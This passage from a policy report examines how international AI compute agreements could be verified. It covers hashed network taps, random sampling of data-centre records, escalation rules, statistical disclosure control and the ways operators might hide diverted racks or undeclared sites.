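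Devices called taps, placed on the network cables, copy the data entering and leaving a group of servers and hash it. Only the hashes leave the site. The operator keeps the data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what the servers were doing. Much like a nested account, the manifest can have a public version that gives only labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", and a private version that contains the details.

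When the verifier picks some hashes at random, the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the same facility. The set has at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared work again and tests whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the isolated set only if all the clusters agree, and it may contain only the hashes that passed.

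The operator also has to be sure that the verifier's taps aren't sending out secrets. Glass fiber splitters, which both sides can inspect under a microscope, give the operator a copy of everything the taps transmit. The operator computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them with that copy.

Under the sampling formula for food inspections, if 3,000 randomly chosen records all prove accurate, an inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whatever the size of the data center. Suppose an operator diverts 50 of its 2,000 racks for 18 days of a 90-day quarter. The records for 0.5% of the quarter's rack-hours would then be false, and about 600 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

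The taps capture only what crosses the boundary around a group of servers, so the design affects the size of the accounting unit. For chatbots and similar services, Cankaya estimates that a group can be as small as a few hundred chips, or a handful of Rubin racks. Training needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster connections between the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a tap of this kind but excludes undeclared data centers from its scope.

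Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers, so that the verifier's equipment would never handle the operator's data. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Range proofs are a simple example. The proofs are slow to produce. In a test Cankaya cites, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an A100 chip. Even at that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's work broke the rules.

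### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If running the work again gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have a fault. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room. The last two failures lead to an investigation. Cankaya leaves negotiators to define it, asking only that both sides agree in advance on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

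For missing hardware, the rules for the 2,000-rack campus might look like this:

| Stage | What leads to it | What inspectors may open | Racks opened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | Start of each quarter | 59 random racks | 59 (3%) |
| Explanation | A rack doesn't match its record | The repair log and parts store for that rack | 59 (3%) |
| Hall | The log doesn't explain the difference | All 100 racks in that hall | About 156 (8%) |
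| Campus sample | Another unexplained rack in the hall | 277 random racks in the other 19 halls | 377 (19%) |
| Full count | An unexplained rack in another hall | Every rack | 2,000 (100%) |

The campus sample includes racks that inspectors have already opened. It has a 95% chance of finding a problem if 1% of the racks in those halls are wrong. Inspectors should be able to resolve most discrepancies at the second stage. For example, if a rack is four chips short, the log should show four repairs, and the four chips should be in the parts store with the right serial numbers.

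Moving to a finer level should reveal only the fields in dispute. Inspectors looking for missing chips need counts and serial numbers but not the tenants' names. If the dispute is about workloads, they need to know what the racks did during the hours in question, but the positions of other customers' racks can stay confidential. Once the operator has explained the discrepancy, reporting should return to the previous level.

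The rules also have to protect the operator from a verifier that raises alarms to see more detail. Cankaya points out that a malicious device can leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a fault, so the two sides should agree on how many faults to tolerate. An agreement could similarly limit the verifier to one unfounded alarm per campus each year. With a 5% false-alarm rate each quarter, an honest verifier would exceed that limit at only 1.4% of campuses in a given year.

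An operator may blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, so the verifier could gain access to the next level of detail after three unexplained mismatches in a year, even if each was small. If the operator refuses to open a record, the agreement could treat the refusal as a violation of procedure, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The verifier would then not have to prove what the operator was hiding.

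### What exists today

Large cryptocurrency exchanges such as Binance, Kraken and OKX routinely use this cryptography to publish commitments to their customers' balances and prove their total, according to *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026). Binance's method takes a 32-core computer about a minute for 700 customer accounts. At that speed, a campus could process 2,000 racks in three minutes or 144,000 chips in under three and a half hours, which is fast enough for a daily account.

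Exchanges' proofs have also had weaknesses that a compute agreement should avoid. Many exchanges have published proofs only once a month, so an insolvent exchange could borrow assets just before the date. A campus could borrow racks in the same way, which is a reason for all campuses to commit every day at the same hour. Exchanges also rely on customers to check their own balances. Mohamed and Karame point out that a customer can secretly agree to let the exchange record a balance of zero, perhaps in return for being paid first. The tenant behind a secret training project would also not complain that its racks were missing from the account, so inspectors have to choose and count racks themselves.

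The arms-control versions are still proposals. After the one by Philippe and colleagues, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposed a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track individual weapons.

Some of the parts needed to produce evidence about workloads already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's calculations exactly, including the rounding errors. Aarne notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that many chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Extending this to a whole data center would take more research and common standards. Cankaya's taps also need a filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has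 yet built one suitable for a treaty. Red teams have not attacked a complete system. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements still have to be built or stress-tested.

The hardware part of a nested account could therefore start much sooner than the workload part. An operator needs only an accurate inventory, ordinary software for the commitments and a willingness to let inspectors in.

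## What would accounts at several levels still reveal, and what would they still miss?

A nested account keeps its lower levels secret only if readers can't work them out from the totals. Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish sales by industry and region, because companies study these tables to learn about their competitors. The offices have rules for deciding which totals are safe to publish, and the same rules work for rack totals.

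### Recovering a hidden figure

Suppose a region has four campuses, owned by the companies Alder, Elm, Fir and Gorse. The state publishes a rack count for the region and for each campus, but Fir asks it to keep Fir's count secret.

| Campus | Actual racks | Published, one figure hidden | Published, two figures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,850 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| Elm | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
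| Fir | 900 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Gorse | 500 | 500 | Hidden |
| Region | 4,650 | 4,650 | 4,650 |

If the state hides only Fir's count, anyone can recover it by subtraction: 4,650 − 1,850 − 1,400 − 500 = 900. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting statistical tables, gives the same example with three branches of an industry. To prevent this, statisticians also hide a second figure that would be harmless to publish by itself, a practice they call secondary suppression.

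Once the state also hides Gorse's count, the public knows only that the two campuses have 1,400 racks together. But Gorse knows it has 500, so it can still calculate that Fir has 900. Outsiders can also get fairly close. If a satellite estimate puts Gorse at 500 racks and is right to within a factor of 1.4, Gorse has between 357 and 700 racks, and Fir has between 700 and 1,043.

The state also has to hide the same figures wherever else they appear. sdcTools' *Frequency tables* warns that one table can undo the protection in another. If Fir tells investors that it has 2,300 racks on two campuses, and a foreign register lists one of them with 1,400, a reader can subtract again and find that the other has 900.

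Secondary suppression would not make diversion harder to detect in a nested account, because the operators' commitments also cover the hidden counts. Inspectors can still open those commitments and check the regional total.

### Totals that one company dominates

Suppression doesn't help a company that owns nearly everything counted in a total. If a region has 5,000 racks and one company owns 4,950 of them, the regional total gives that company's count to within about 1%.

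Two large companies can also expose each other. In an example from sdcTools, the largest company contributes 50,000 to a total of 100,000, and the second largest contributes 49,000. By subtracting its own figure, the second company learns that its competitor has at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. Statisticians detect such cases with the p% rule, which treats a total as unsafe if

X − x1 − x2 < (p / 100) × x1

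X is the total, x1 and x2 are the two largest contributions, and p is a margin that the office chooses. The left side is the combined contribution of all the other companies, which is the only thing that keeps the second-largest company from working out the largest one's figure exactly.

The combined count for Fir and Gorse fails this test at any margin because it includes no other companies. If the state also hides Elm's count, the three hidden counts total 2,800. Gorse's 500 racks are then the remainder, which passes with p set at 10 because it exceeds 10% of Elm's 1,400, or 140. Fir could conclude only that Elm has at most 1,900 racks. But the office has to add up each owner's sites before it applies the rule. If Elm and Gorse belonged to the same company, the 2,800 racks would have only two owners, and each could calculate the other's share.

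The p% rule would probably hide much of a compute register, because a few companies own so much of the hardware. Foreign trade statisticians had a similar problem and now protect only the companies that ask for protection, but most AI companies would presumably ask.

A treaty would add another difficulty because two rival states that negotiated the rule would both know the value of p, and according to sdcTools it is essential to keep that value secret. The states would do better to publish only totals to which many companies of similar size contribute, even if that means combining several countries. A rival state that receives campus totals under the agreement will learn each campus's size regardless of what is published, and negotiators should count this as a disclosure.

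### What successive reports reveal

Suppose the region's total rises from 4,650 racks to 4,800 in the next quarter. If only Alder has announced an expansion, readers will assume the 150 new racks are Alder's, even if the state publishes no campus figures.

A change in what the total covers can be even more revealing. If the state moves Fir's campus to a neighboring region on its map and nothing else changes, the old region's total drops by exactly 900. sdcTools gives the example of two versions of a census area. Each table looks harmless, but subtracting one from the other isolates five single-person households. Hiding individual figures does not prevent such comparisons, so an office has to keep its definitions stable or make the published numbers less exact.

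### Rounding, noise and delay

Rounding to the nearest 500 would turn the region's two totals into 4,500 and 5,000, so readers would know only that the region had added between 1 and 999 racks. But with daily reports, they would see the rounded figure change on the day the region passed 4,750, and would then know the total almost exactly.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Suppose the operator of a campus with 1,400 racks adds a new random error, with a standard deviation of 100 racks, to its count every day. After 90 days the errors largely cancel, and the average reported count is typically within about 10 racks of the truth. If the operator instead used the same error every day, anyone could find the exact change by subtracting one report from the next. Less frequent reports would protect the operator better.

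The same noise would make diversion much harder to detect for a verifier that had no other figure. Suppose the operator has removed 70 of its 1,400 racks, and the verifier counts all those that remain. If the declaration were exact, the loss would be obvious. With the noisy declaration, the verifier has to tolerate shortfalls of up to 164 racks to keep false alarms at 5%, and it would detect the removal only 17% of the time. If the operator declared a range of 1,000 to 1,500 racks, the verifier could not detect the removal at all, because the remaining 1,330 racks fall within that range.

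Delaying an account mainly postpones what it reveals. Late publication protects prices and rack layouts fairly well, because that information soon goes out of date. But if the verifier also had to wait 90 days, a single diverted Rubin rack could reach the draft treaty's training limit five times before anyone checked.

A nested account can avoid most of these problems by letting inspectors check the exact count now and giving the public a rounded figure next year. This works only if both states trust the inspectors. A state that insists on checking its rival itself, using rounded or delayed figures, will miss much of what inspectors could find.

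### What inspectors learn from a sample

Random checks also let inspectors estimate information they were not meant to have. At the end of June, Alder's campus had 1,850 racks, and its tenant Birch rented 1,350 of them, or 73%. If inspectors open 59 records each quarter and every record names the tenant, they can use the year's 236 records to estimate Birch's share to within about 6 percentage points, assuming it stays the same. Birch's rent of $486 million a month is public, so inspectors could then calculate its price per chip to within about 8% without opening most of the records.

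Alder can prevent this by opening only the fields a check requires. For the November 2026 rule, an inspector needs to know only whether the tenant's parent company is in a restricted country. Workload checks are harder to limit, and Baker and colleagues warn that the monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that the inspected side scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

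### Challenges as a way to collect secrets

A verifier can learn more by raising alarms than by waiting for random checks. Suppose an agreement allows one unfounded alarm per campus each year, and each alarm gives the verifier access to a hall of 100 racks. On a campus with 20 halls, a hostile verifier could see five of them in five years, and it would choose the ones with the newest machines.

Nuclear inspections offer some protection against this. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the information that states provide under the Additional Protocol. At many of the locations the Protocol covers, they may ask for access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and their written notice must state why they are visiting and what they plan to do. Compute verifiers could likewise be required to name the record that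 doesn't match.

Limits on challenges can also help a cheating operator, which could provoke an alarm with a harmless error, explain the error, and start diverting racks once the verifier had used up its challenges. To prevent this, a challenge prompted by an alarm should count toward the limit only if the operator's records had matched from the start. Random checks should not count, because the verifier can't aim them at a particular secret.

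Some responses to an alarm reveal very little. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could first ask for clarification and, if doubts persisted, demand a pause of the computers in question. At $5,000 per chip per month, pausing 50 Rubin racks would cost an operator about $18 million a month in lost rent but disclose no secrets. Pauses could be abused too, so the agreement might make the verifier pay for unfounded ones.

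### False accounts that add up

Suppose the operator of a 2,000-rack campus has moved 50 racks to a secret site. The operator still records 72 chips for every rack, including the missing ones, commits to these records and declares 144,000 chips. The hall totals add up, and every record matches its commitment because the commitment fixes whatever the operator wrote, even if it was false.

If inspectors visited 59 random positions, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one empty. Without the visit, the account provides none of this evidence and is no better than the existing compute rules in the EU, the United States and the UK, which, as Ansari points out, rely on companies' own figures with no independent technical check.

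The IAEA lists several ways to make a false nuclear account look right. An operator can overstate what it shipped or discarded, understate what it received, or put dummy fuel assemblies in place of missing ones. In a data center, a dummy might be a rack of old chips labeled as newer models, which a short speed test would expose. The test would reveal little that chip makers don't already publish.

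Other companies' records can also expose a false account. Each chip delivery should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's books, so an operator that leaves one out needs the seller to do the same. Comparing the books would show the verifier how many chips the seller supplies to each customer, which is a commercial secret separate from the tenants' workloads.

Some false entries may have nothing to do with diversion. sdcTools notes that a company may give a statistical office inaccurate figures if it expects competitors to work out its data from the published tables. A compute operator might do the same to hide a customer. The verifier would find a false record and could easily mistake it for evidence of a secret training project. Protecting secrets well therefore also improves detection, because it gives operators less reason to falsify their records.

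A better account of declared racks does little to catch an operator who cheats elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a careful violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose rack counts would expose 95% of violations, workload checks 60% and searches for hidden sites 20%. An operator free to choose would build a hidden site, and the system would detect it about 20% of the time.

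### Changes of use between reports

An operator can reallocate compute in place between two reports. Evidence from banking suggests that reporting dates influence behavior. The world's most important banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends largely on their year-end activities. SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* explains that such rules invite "window dressing", where banks temporarily cut back before the reporting date. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam studied large international banks over eight years and found that the most important ones reduced their exposures about twice as strongly as the others at year-end, then built them up again early in the new year.

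Business Recorder's *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital requirements* reports that regulators proposed using averages over the whole year instead of year-end figures. Compute declarations could also use averages. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 racks for a chatbot but moves 50 of them to a secret project for 72 days of a 90-day quarter, returning them before the quarter ends. The operator could truthfully report 1,000 chatbot racks on the last day, but the true average for the quarter would be 960.

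Averages work for banks because a bank can window-dress while filing true figures. An operator hiding a prohibited training run would declare a false average of 1,000. Daily commitments leave less time between reports, but the verifier still needs evidence of what the racks did all day. Compute accounting can supply some of this evidence, though with the large errors described earlier, and re-running samples of the work can supply more.

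These workload checks bring back the original confidentiality problem. Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as "fundamentally in tension", which fairly describes today's technology for checking workloads. It is too pessimistic for chip counts, because a range proof can show that a total is below a limit while revealing nothing else. Isolated computers that report only whether a workload passed would remove most of the conflict for workloads if they proved secure.

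Scher and Thiergart describe a less revealing option, which is to make some racks unsuitable for large training runs. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. They would still learn how much of the campus is reserved for serving users, and the operator could no longer switch those racks to training when demand fell.

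This protection may weaken as training methods improve. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one of these projects, the computers exchanged their results only once every 38 minutes.

### Racks that count twice

An operator with several sites can also exploit differences in their reporting dates. Suppose it has declared 2,000 racks on each of two campuses but has secretly sold 100 from the southern one. Inspectors count the northern campus on March 31 and the southern one on April 15. Between the counts, the operator trucks 100 racks south, so both counts come to 2,000.

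Nuclear inspectors call this "borrowing". The IAEA counters it by inspecting two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. At fuel factories, random visits combined with mailbox declarations can serve the same purpose. On the compute campuses, 59 random checks at each site on the same day would have about a 95% chance of finding a gap, however the operator divided the shortage. Checking serial numbers across both campuses would also help. These checks cover only hardware, so they would reveal little about customers. But the campuses may be in different countries, and then both governments would have to admit inspectors on the same day.

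Work can move between sites much faster than racks can. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. No single company's account would show the whole run, even if every entry were true.

To notice such a run, somebody has to combine the records of competing cloud companies customer by customer, which brings back almost all of the confidentiality problem. Additive commitments would help somewhat. The companies could commit to the amount of computing each customer used and prove that the customer's total was below the limit without revealing their separate figures. Someone would still have to work out whether two differently named customers had the same owner. An inspecting body could do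 this if the cloud companies trusted it with their customer lists.

### Sites that nobody declares

A nested account can't show an undeclared site, because the site's chips are missing from every level. In the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors learned how serious such omissions can be after undeclared nuclear material was found in some states with full inspection agreements. In 1993, the IAEA began a program to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol.

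The strongest evidence about new chips would come from their makers' records, which can show that some chips are missing from the register. Collecting these records exposes the makers' output and customers, but doesn't require operators to reveal their workloads.

People who work on a hidden project may also report it. Baker and colleagues note that the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names and the one for Google's Gemini has 1,254. A secret project would probably involve far fewer people. If each of 50 insiders had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With 10 insiders, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need. They suggest limiting staff interviews to a narrow, agreed scope, so that questions about hidden sites don't extend to algorithms.

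Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centers without the inspected state's cooperation and without requiring operators to declare more. But a government may be unwilling to show how it learned about a site, and an accusation without evidence looks much like an attempt to collect secrets. Satellite images are easier to share, although a state could hide a data center underground or inside an ordinary factory.

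Training methods partly determine how small a site the verifier needs to find. Scher and Thiergart think that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring, because several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Five thousand Rubin chips would fill only 70 racks. An operator could also combine different kinds of violation, doing 60% of a prohibited run on declared racks and the rest at a hidden site, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at perhaps half the overall limit.

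A search for hidden sites eventually leads inspectors to buildings that are not in the account, and some of these will hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to AI. Managed access can limit what inspectors see, since they only need to establish that the building has no significant number of AI chips. Sometimes they may not need to enter. For example, a building with a power supply of at most 1 MW could run no more than three Rubin racks at full load, at 260 kW per rack. That would rule out a large cluster, but not a prohibited training run on a single rack.
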